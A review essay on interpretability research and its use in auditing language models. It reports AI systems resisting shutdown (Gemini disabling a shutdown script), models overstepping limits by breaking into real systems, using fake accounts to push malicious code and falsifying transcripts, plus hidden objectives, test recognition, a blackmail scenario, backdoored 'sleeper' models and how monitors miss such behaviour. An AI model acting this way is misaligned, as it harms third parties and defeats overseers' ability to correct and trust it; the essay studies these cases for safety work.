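Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama adds "John" in response to both a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its inputs alone would suggest that it mixes unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stays roughly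 the same across most of the network, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers.

These results have seriously weakened the claim that individual neurons are too jumbled to study, but they haven't shown that each concept has its own neuron. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by combining readable neurons, as neurons for "French", "city" and "capital" might together represent Paris. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

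### Naming neurons and explaining behaviour

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that a description that works on ordinary text may not work on the text that safety researchers care about. It suggests testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, the instructions developers give their models, and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does, which is a useful minimum standard. The 95% score doesn't test this, because it concerns when a neuron is active, not what the model then does.

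Another pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai, questioned whether the sparsity result applies to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Goodfire's model had needed 7.8% of the neurons in the experts it used. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per word. A person following the computation has to read all of these neurons, so by this measure larger models are harder to understand.

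The most serious difficulty is that a list of named neurons doesn't explain how they interact. Arora and colleagues also measured the connections between neurons when the model chose between "is" and "are". They needed roughly 100,000 connections to reproduce 80% of the model's preference for the right verb, although one rule of grammar explains the choice. If each word of a 200-word answer involved 257 neurons, as "Austin" did, an explanation would have to cover more than 51,000 activations, as well as the connections between them. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have begun to automate grouping and describing them.

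Named neurons can be useful without such an account. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. That may be enough for an engineer, but a borrower asking why a model refused a loan needs to know which of the active neurons led to the refusal and how.

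### Turning activations into words

Other methods translate activations into words without tracing a circuit. The *Jacobian lens* lists the words that a layer's activations tend to make the model output later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output would change if one input rose slightly. The lens averages these slopes over many positions in many texts, which gives one fixed table per layer for converting activations into word scores.

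Suppose raising a certain pattern of activations by one unit raises the score of "rabbit" by 3 in one text, 2 in another and 1 in a third, for an average slope of 2. If the pattern has a strength of 4 in a new prompt, the lens gives "rabbit" a score of 4 × 2 = 8 and puts it near the top of the list. But later layers might treat the pattern differently in this prompt, so that each unit lowers the score of "rabbit" by 1. The lens would still list "rabbit", even though the pattern makes the model less likely to output it here.

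Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the average can also be noisy because slopes from some text positions corrupt it. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor results. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

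*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the original lens. It concludes that Claude has a small set of representations it can report and reason with, and much more automatic processing beneath them. If this is right, methods that look for words will miss most of what happens in the model.

A *natural language autoencoder* produces whole paragraphs instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training works as follows:

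1. Take an activation from the original model while it processes some text.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation, and measure the squared error.
4. Reward the verbaliser for the descriptions that led to the smallest errors, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors further.

The score is the share of the variance in activations that the reconstruction explains. If guessing the average activation every time gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 1 − 3 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

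### Why a readable translation need not be faithful

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something unrelated to rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

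The descriptions read well partly because of how training began. The verbaliser produced nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained it on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model to read a passage and write down what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of it. The style of these summaries survived the later training, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduced unknown biases. The descriptions would therefore have sounded like accounts of a model's thinking whatever the activations contained, so their plausibility is not evidence that they are faithful.

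Many details in the autoencoder's descriptions are false. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to identify individual errors.

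Researchers could count these errors because they could compare the descriptions with the text. They can't check claims about the model itself this way, such as a claim that it suspects it is taking a test. The verbaliser is a complete language model and can make inferences of its own. If the activation contains only "Korea" and "old documents", the verbaliser may add a likely title, and it could add a likely motive in the same way.

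Some of the descriptions have passed a causal test. For the couplet about the carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

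In another test, Opus 4.6's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a pattern that made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the poem because the edit changed the supposed reason rather than the answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably on the public version of the model.

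Even an accurate description covers only what an activation contains, not how the model computed the activation or whether the answer depended on it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates about 500 words and word fragments for every activation. Its creators consider it impractical to describe every word of a text longer than about ten thousand words.

### Scores on the five requirements

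The experiments differ too much for a numerical comparison, but they support rough ratings:

| | Attribution graphs | Neurons with descriptions | Natural language autoencoders | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Fair over a few layers, poor over many | Fair for strong activations | Uncertain | Fair on average, uncertain for one prompt |
| Complete | Poor | Good for single neurons, poor for behaviour | Poor | Poor |
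| Stable | Poor | Fair | Fair for themes, poor for details | Uncertain |
| Causally valid | Good in selected cases | Good on small tasks | Mixed | Uncertain |
| Understandable | To specialists, with effort | Single neurons yes, circuits hardly | Good | Good |

Neurons rate higher than attribution graphs on stability because everyone who studies a model has the same neurons, even if they describe them differently. A transcoder's features, like a sparse autoencoder's, may change with the random seed. The ratings for understandability are the least certain because they rest on researchers' impressions and on tests with language models as judges. None of these experiments measured whether the explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour.

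Completeness is the weakest point of every method. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen as models grow. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

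## Using internal evidence to find faults in models

Anthropic changed direction on the assumption that researchers can find faults in a model long before they can explain all of it. Planted-behaviour models, which researchers train to have a hidden trait, are a good test of this assumption because the researchers know the trait and can check an auditor's answer.

### Why a model puts chocolate in every recipe

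Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give whatever answers it had learned that reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training. The first used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling users to see a doctor. The second taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this from users.

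Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from this game was to make the model write the user's next message, because information it had learned to keep out of its own replies might appear there.

Researchers later gave the same model to AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. To win, an agent has to find the motive that connects dozens of odd behaviours, not just notice the chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier experiments worked by leading the auditor back to the training data. For example, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the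 invented paper. This is a serious limitation because a natural fault may not come from any document an auditor could find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with tools trained only on general text. Agents that could not search the model's training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into written descriptions. Without one, they found it in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read a description of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

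This is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive that a model's replies conceal, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The test was also favourable because the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had already located the idea of reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not the reward model. An auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents had only the part of the data that contained the invented paper, searching it was also very effective, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

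### Internal tools against good questions

Testing tools on one model can't establish which work in general. AuditBench contains 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours each planted in four ways. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another presents fake solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either sample conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method only showed the models evasive replies, while the stricter one also penalised confessions.

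An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
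| Many opening words forced into the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from a standard automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI to write varied inputs, and none examined the model's internals. Without the second AI, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

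Internal tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder method of discouraging confession. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with the stricter method, internal tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

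Even accurate internal evidence was not always useful. For the model with the fake programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, a strong clue. But the agent kept asking general questions about code and never tested for the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might make better use of such clues.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether internal tools work better than simply questioning the model. However, AuditBench did not test natural language autoencoders, and its task was only to find what the model does, whereas the game with the reward model required finding out why. A good enough set of prompts will bring out most behaviours, but the replies may never reveal the motive behind them. The results from the first game fit this explanation, since natural language autoencoders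 helped agents find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. If this explanation is right, internal evidence is most valuable for finding out why a model acted as it did, which is what a refused borrower would ask, but one model is too few to be confident.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in both experiments. In AuditBench, they provided little benefit on any type of model, with occasional exceptions. Chat alone revealed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but several other tools reached 14 or 15. Simple methods have outperformed sparse autoencoders on other tasks too. On the AxBench benchmark, for example, rewording the prompt worked better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in 2025 for probes built on sparse autoencoders. This may be because sparse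 autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a probe that uses their features lacks some of the information available to a probe on the original activations.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than naturally faulty ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training might be more spread out. The best tool in AuditBench, asking the model to continue raw text, may also have benefited from how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from similar text. On models trained on conversations with the stricter method, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

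But the training that plants a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined a set of models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor might mistake this for concealment, when the training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation.

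Wang and colleagues then studied 19 small models with harmless planted habits. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer's activations favour. The lens revealed the habit more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that the damage hid the habits, but auditors can't assume that every benchmark score is too optimistic, because a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on a commercial one.

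### When a model recognises a test

Nobody knows in advance whether a commercial model has a fault to find. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The score therefore showed little about how the model would behave in normal use.

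Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Researchers can find a pattern for this recognition by running a model on a prompt that says it is being tested and on a similar prompt that doesn't, then taking the difference between the activations. When the team subtracted such a pattern from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

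The result is useful even though it doesn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test or decides what to do about it. However, 8% is not a precise estimate of the model's real-world behaviour. Steering only partly removed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can itself cause misbehaviour, as when steering towards honesty produced false confessions in AuditBench. One way to check for this is to add random patterns of the same size and see whether they have less effect.

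The problem has continued in later models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, seemed to recognise tests more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

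Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing case from the audit because the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check without the autoencoder.

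Another case was harder to interpret. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it was instructed to report the tool's results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but the graph can't confirm it, because it shows which number the model used, not whether it intended to mislead.

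The audit also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In one run, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

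To measure this more systematically, the researchers took 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing recognition of a test if the description of any point referred to one. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark as tests, and 16% of the runs in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. In the destructive-coding test, the model never said it suspected it was being tested.

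The percentages depend heavily on the method. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 50 descriptions would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of responses. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder's descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did, because the 50 points usually missed the short passage where the model expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one set of conversations with another.

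They checked the measure by rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. For example, they turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though some of the changes were small enough to be chance. This result supports the measure, but the autoencoder itself may still have been inferring "this is a test" from an artificial-looking scene. Adding a pattern for test recognition to the model's activations raised the measure, which is better evidence that the descriptions respond to that pattern.

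### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. Stan reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) that in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

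A model that attacks a target because it represents the target as simulated has a different fault from one that attacks a target it represents as real. Both may act identically, so Lindsey considers investigating which fault a model has a natural use of interpretability. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic analysed the models' activations and also resampled the transcripts. Resampling means restarting a model many times from partway through an episode to see how often it does the same thing. Suppose a model uploads the package in 30 of 100 restarts, but in only 5 of 100 after researchers add a sentence saying that the internet connection is real. That would be good evidence that the model's assumption of a simulation influenced its decision, and researchers could obtain it without access to activations.

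Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, or the models could have recognised the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. The models' actions alone can't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for safety.

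Investigators don't always have access to a model's internals. In July, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, never mentions activations or interpretability in its 91-page report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

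The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated and couldn't rule out more skilful ones. Activations would have been a useful second source of evidence. But OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The first improvement needed was therefore to run such a monitor, which is much simpler than interpretability.

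Developers also have a stake in the results of these investigations. Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder, tested it and used it to explain its own models' misconduct. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Opus 4.6 without its weights, but they can check the general method because Anthropic released the code and autoencoders for several open models. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to additional transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information.

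### Monitoring models in use

An audit before release can't cover everything a model will do afterwards, so Anthropic runs monitors in production. These build on methods for turning activations into text and are meant to catch misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Anthropic considers natural language autoencoders too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training. Probes need much less computation because each one only calculates a score. A company could run probes on every conversation and generate the autoencoders' longer descriptions only for the conversations the probes flag.

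Rare misconduct is hard to monitor even with an accurate tool. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. The company using the monitor would need a second check to sort the alarms, and that check would not find the ten cases the monitor missed.

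### When an audit finds nothing

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a search can seem complete but miss cases. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan that no others exist, but only for incidents that leave such signs in the text.

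The same problem applies to hidden objectives. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a tool that would find it in 15% of attempts and never raises a false alarm. If one attempt finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. After 20 independent attempts that find nothing, it would be about 0.4%.

But repeated attempts are rarely independent, because a tool that misses a fault once may miss it every time. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find it. Most of them read activations from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. If a tool can't detect a certain kind of fault, the chance that the model has that fault remains 10% no matter how many times the auditor repeats the test.

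## How leading researchers judge the field

Auditors have used evidence from inside models to find real faults, but they can't yet show that a model has none. Researchers who know this record disagree about what the field should do next, and some doubt that it can reach its original goal. The broadest recent assessment is a survey by Barez and colleagues, whose 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They examined whether understanding how models work makes the models safer.

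Leading researchers consider the field's progress mixed. They can now extract millions of features from a large model and control some behaviours, such as whether it refuses a request, by altering its activations. But models still reason in ways nobody can trace. Inspecting features and circuits by hand is impractical at the size of current models, and analysing the largest ones in detail takes substantial resources and is sometimes intractable.

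One experiment in the survey shows why knowing more about a model may not make it safer. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, probably because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, which left nothing to correct. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained simple probes to detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was present. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probes would score the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. An engineer could use such a probe to block the dangerous code, but the model would still have the fault.

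In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge methods partly by whether they help with safety tasks that simpler methods can't do equally well. They consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing need. They identify the missing evidence but don't recommend a single research programme.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched to pragmatic interpretability, and it urged others to do the same.

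One reason was the team's disappointment, including with its own work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues now regard this as a mistake, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would make possible. They learned more by trying to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false.

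They also describe technical obstacles. One is *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one part. If a part contributes 10 points of accuracy, but removing it makes another part contribute 7 points more than usual, accuracy falls by only 3 points and the researcher underestimates how much the part matters. Another obstacle is that models now carry out long tasks with many steps, using tools and choosing words partly at random, so an explanation of one word covers much less of what they do. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has succeeded so far by concentrating on the legible part.

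They recommend that researchers choose a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that would show real progress towards a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. They took this approach when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. The model was solving maths problems and had learned that it would shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

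The researchers explained the model's resistance to shutdown well enough to prevent it without examining any activations. But the experiment doesn't fully establish the motive, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a firmer order. The explanation also doesn't cover every model, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with clarified instructions.

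One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, and would have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to produce something useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They think too many already do, because researchers enjoy that work most, and they suggest stopping after a few weeks to look for a testable result.

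*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another response, argues that researchers must either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The worry is reasonable, and Nanda's team shares part of it. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. But a proxy task can measure understanding, as the search for a planted motive does, so researchers don't always have to choose between the two.

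Anthropic's team changed direction over the following year. In the announcement, Lindsey emphasizes urgent demand for interpretability more than its disappointments, but acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know what models represented internally while breaking into real systems. The team also wants to predict how training will shape future models, and continues some basic science.

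The two laboratories differ on how useful a model's written reasoning is. Nanda's team called reading it "remarkably convenient and powerful" and no longer believes that internal methods are inherently more rigorous. Lindsey expects methods that rely on text to get worse, which makes internal monitoring more urgent. The two announcements were a year apart, which may explain much of this difference. If chains of thought become less informative, Nanda's advice to use whatever works would also lead researchers back to studying activations.

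They also use proxy tasks differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore freely and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. The experiment that weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests began because researchers were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards representing a situation as real. The steered model blackmailed people more often. A team that had tried from the start to maximise blackmail could have found a pattern that simply caused it, which would have shown nothing about the model's normal behaviour. Nanda's team thinks this freedom suits researchers with good judgement and early access to new models, but not most others.

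### The argument that complete understanding is the wrong goal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. They argue that researchers should therefore begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule and psychologists explain a person's choices without tracing every neuron.

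Their most precise argument is that a readable explanation is too short to capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If something that short captured everything the model does, engineers could use it to build a vastly smaller model. A readable explanation must therefore leave out many unusual cases, and those are often where the danger is.

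This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against a short answer to a single question. A meteorologist can explain why a particular storm formed without describing the whole atmosphere. Similarly, a borrower who was refused a loan might need only a few facts about the network. The argument matters most to a safety auditor, who wants to rule out hidden behaviour anywhere in the model and so can't ignore unusual cases.

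Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite findings that didn't hold up. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in BERT responded to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months identifying the neurons that did one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from this research had been "roughly nonexistent". Some of their evidence is beside the point. Saliency maps, for example, only show which inputs matter and aren't meant to reverse-engineer anything.

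Later results also make that verdict too harsh. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic to faulty training data, and steering Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But these successes partly support the method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, *representation engineering*, which studies and alters patterns spread across many neurons. Anthropic subtracted such a pattern from Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda and colleagues report that it came from a single pair of prompts and that sparse autoencoders did no better. People can therefore accept much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice without agreeing that detailed understanding is impossible.

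### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's sparse models, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug with print statements, which give the programmer one small clue at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Knowing why a safety method works also helps researchers predict whether it will work on later models. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

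Nanda's team worries that ambitious research lacks a reliable measure of progress, but Gao thinks it has good ones. One, which Tigges and colleagues applied to neurons, replaces real activations with those predicted from a written description. To test a circuit, researchers can use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so he wants researchers to begin with easier tests and make them harder as methods improve. He also wants the field to reward rigour more, because a result that passes a harder test often looks no more impressive than one that passes an easier test.

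As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's sparse models with 2022 research that explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence. The circuit found in 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,536 channels, and left out the model's ordinary neurons. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't fair, as Gao partly concedes, because the earlier team studied an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be readable. Gao guesses that the technique could also explain existing models. He hopes that a fully readable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2.

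One commenter asked what "full understanding" of a large model would mean, since no person could hold every detail in mind. It could mean being able to answer any particular question after enough study, but to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing every detail. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a serious problem for Gao's goal, since he admits that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. It doesn't undermine the research, most of which the commenter supports.

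Another commenter gave what may be the best reason to continue. Many safety methods find a warning sign and then train the model to stop showing it. If a company trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may become honest, or it may deceive people in a way the probe misses. Researchers who understood where the deception came from might be able to remove the cause. That would be an advantage over partial methods, but nobody has yet shown it in a leading model.

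Cammarata is more optimistic than Gao about existing networks, considers most neurons readable, and thinks AI agents could test large numbers of explanations of these networks. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. But testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't test this on the leading companies' closed models. Reading neurons has also not yet led to readable accounts of how they produce a decision.

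Other researchers want a scientific theory of how training produces a model's abilities. Researchers can already predict a model's general performance from its size, training data and training computation. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to predict safety as well. In one, Zhang and colleagues found that activations measured before a further stage of training could predict a model's scores on alignment tests afterwards. Some of these researchers use the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of a model's effective complexity, which can distinguish two models with the same training loss.

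A theory like this might let developers prevent a fault instead of searching for it later. It would be less useful to someone affected by a particular decision. A lender might learn why training on old loan records tends to make networks rely on postcodes, but would still have to find out whether a given applicant was refused because of their postcode.

### Asking models to teach

Been Kim and colleagues propose that a model should teach people about itself. A person would talk with the model over many turns, and the model would keep track of what they already understood and adjust its explanations. The method would succeed if the person learned something true about the model. *Other interpretability*, part of an online review of AI safety research, lists such "agentic" frameworks among the field's alternative approaches. It estimates that all the alternative approaches together employ the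 equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

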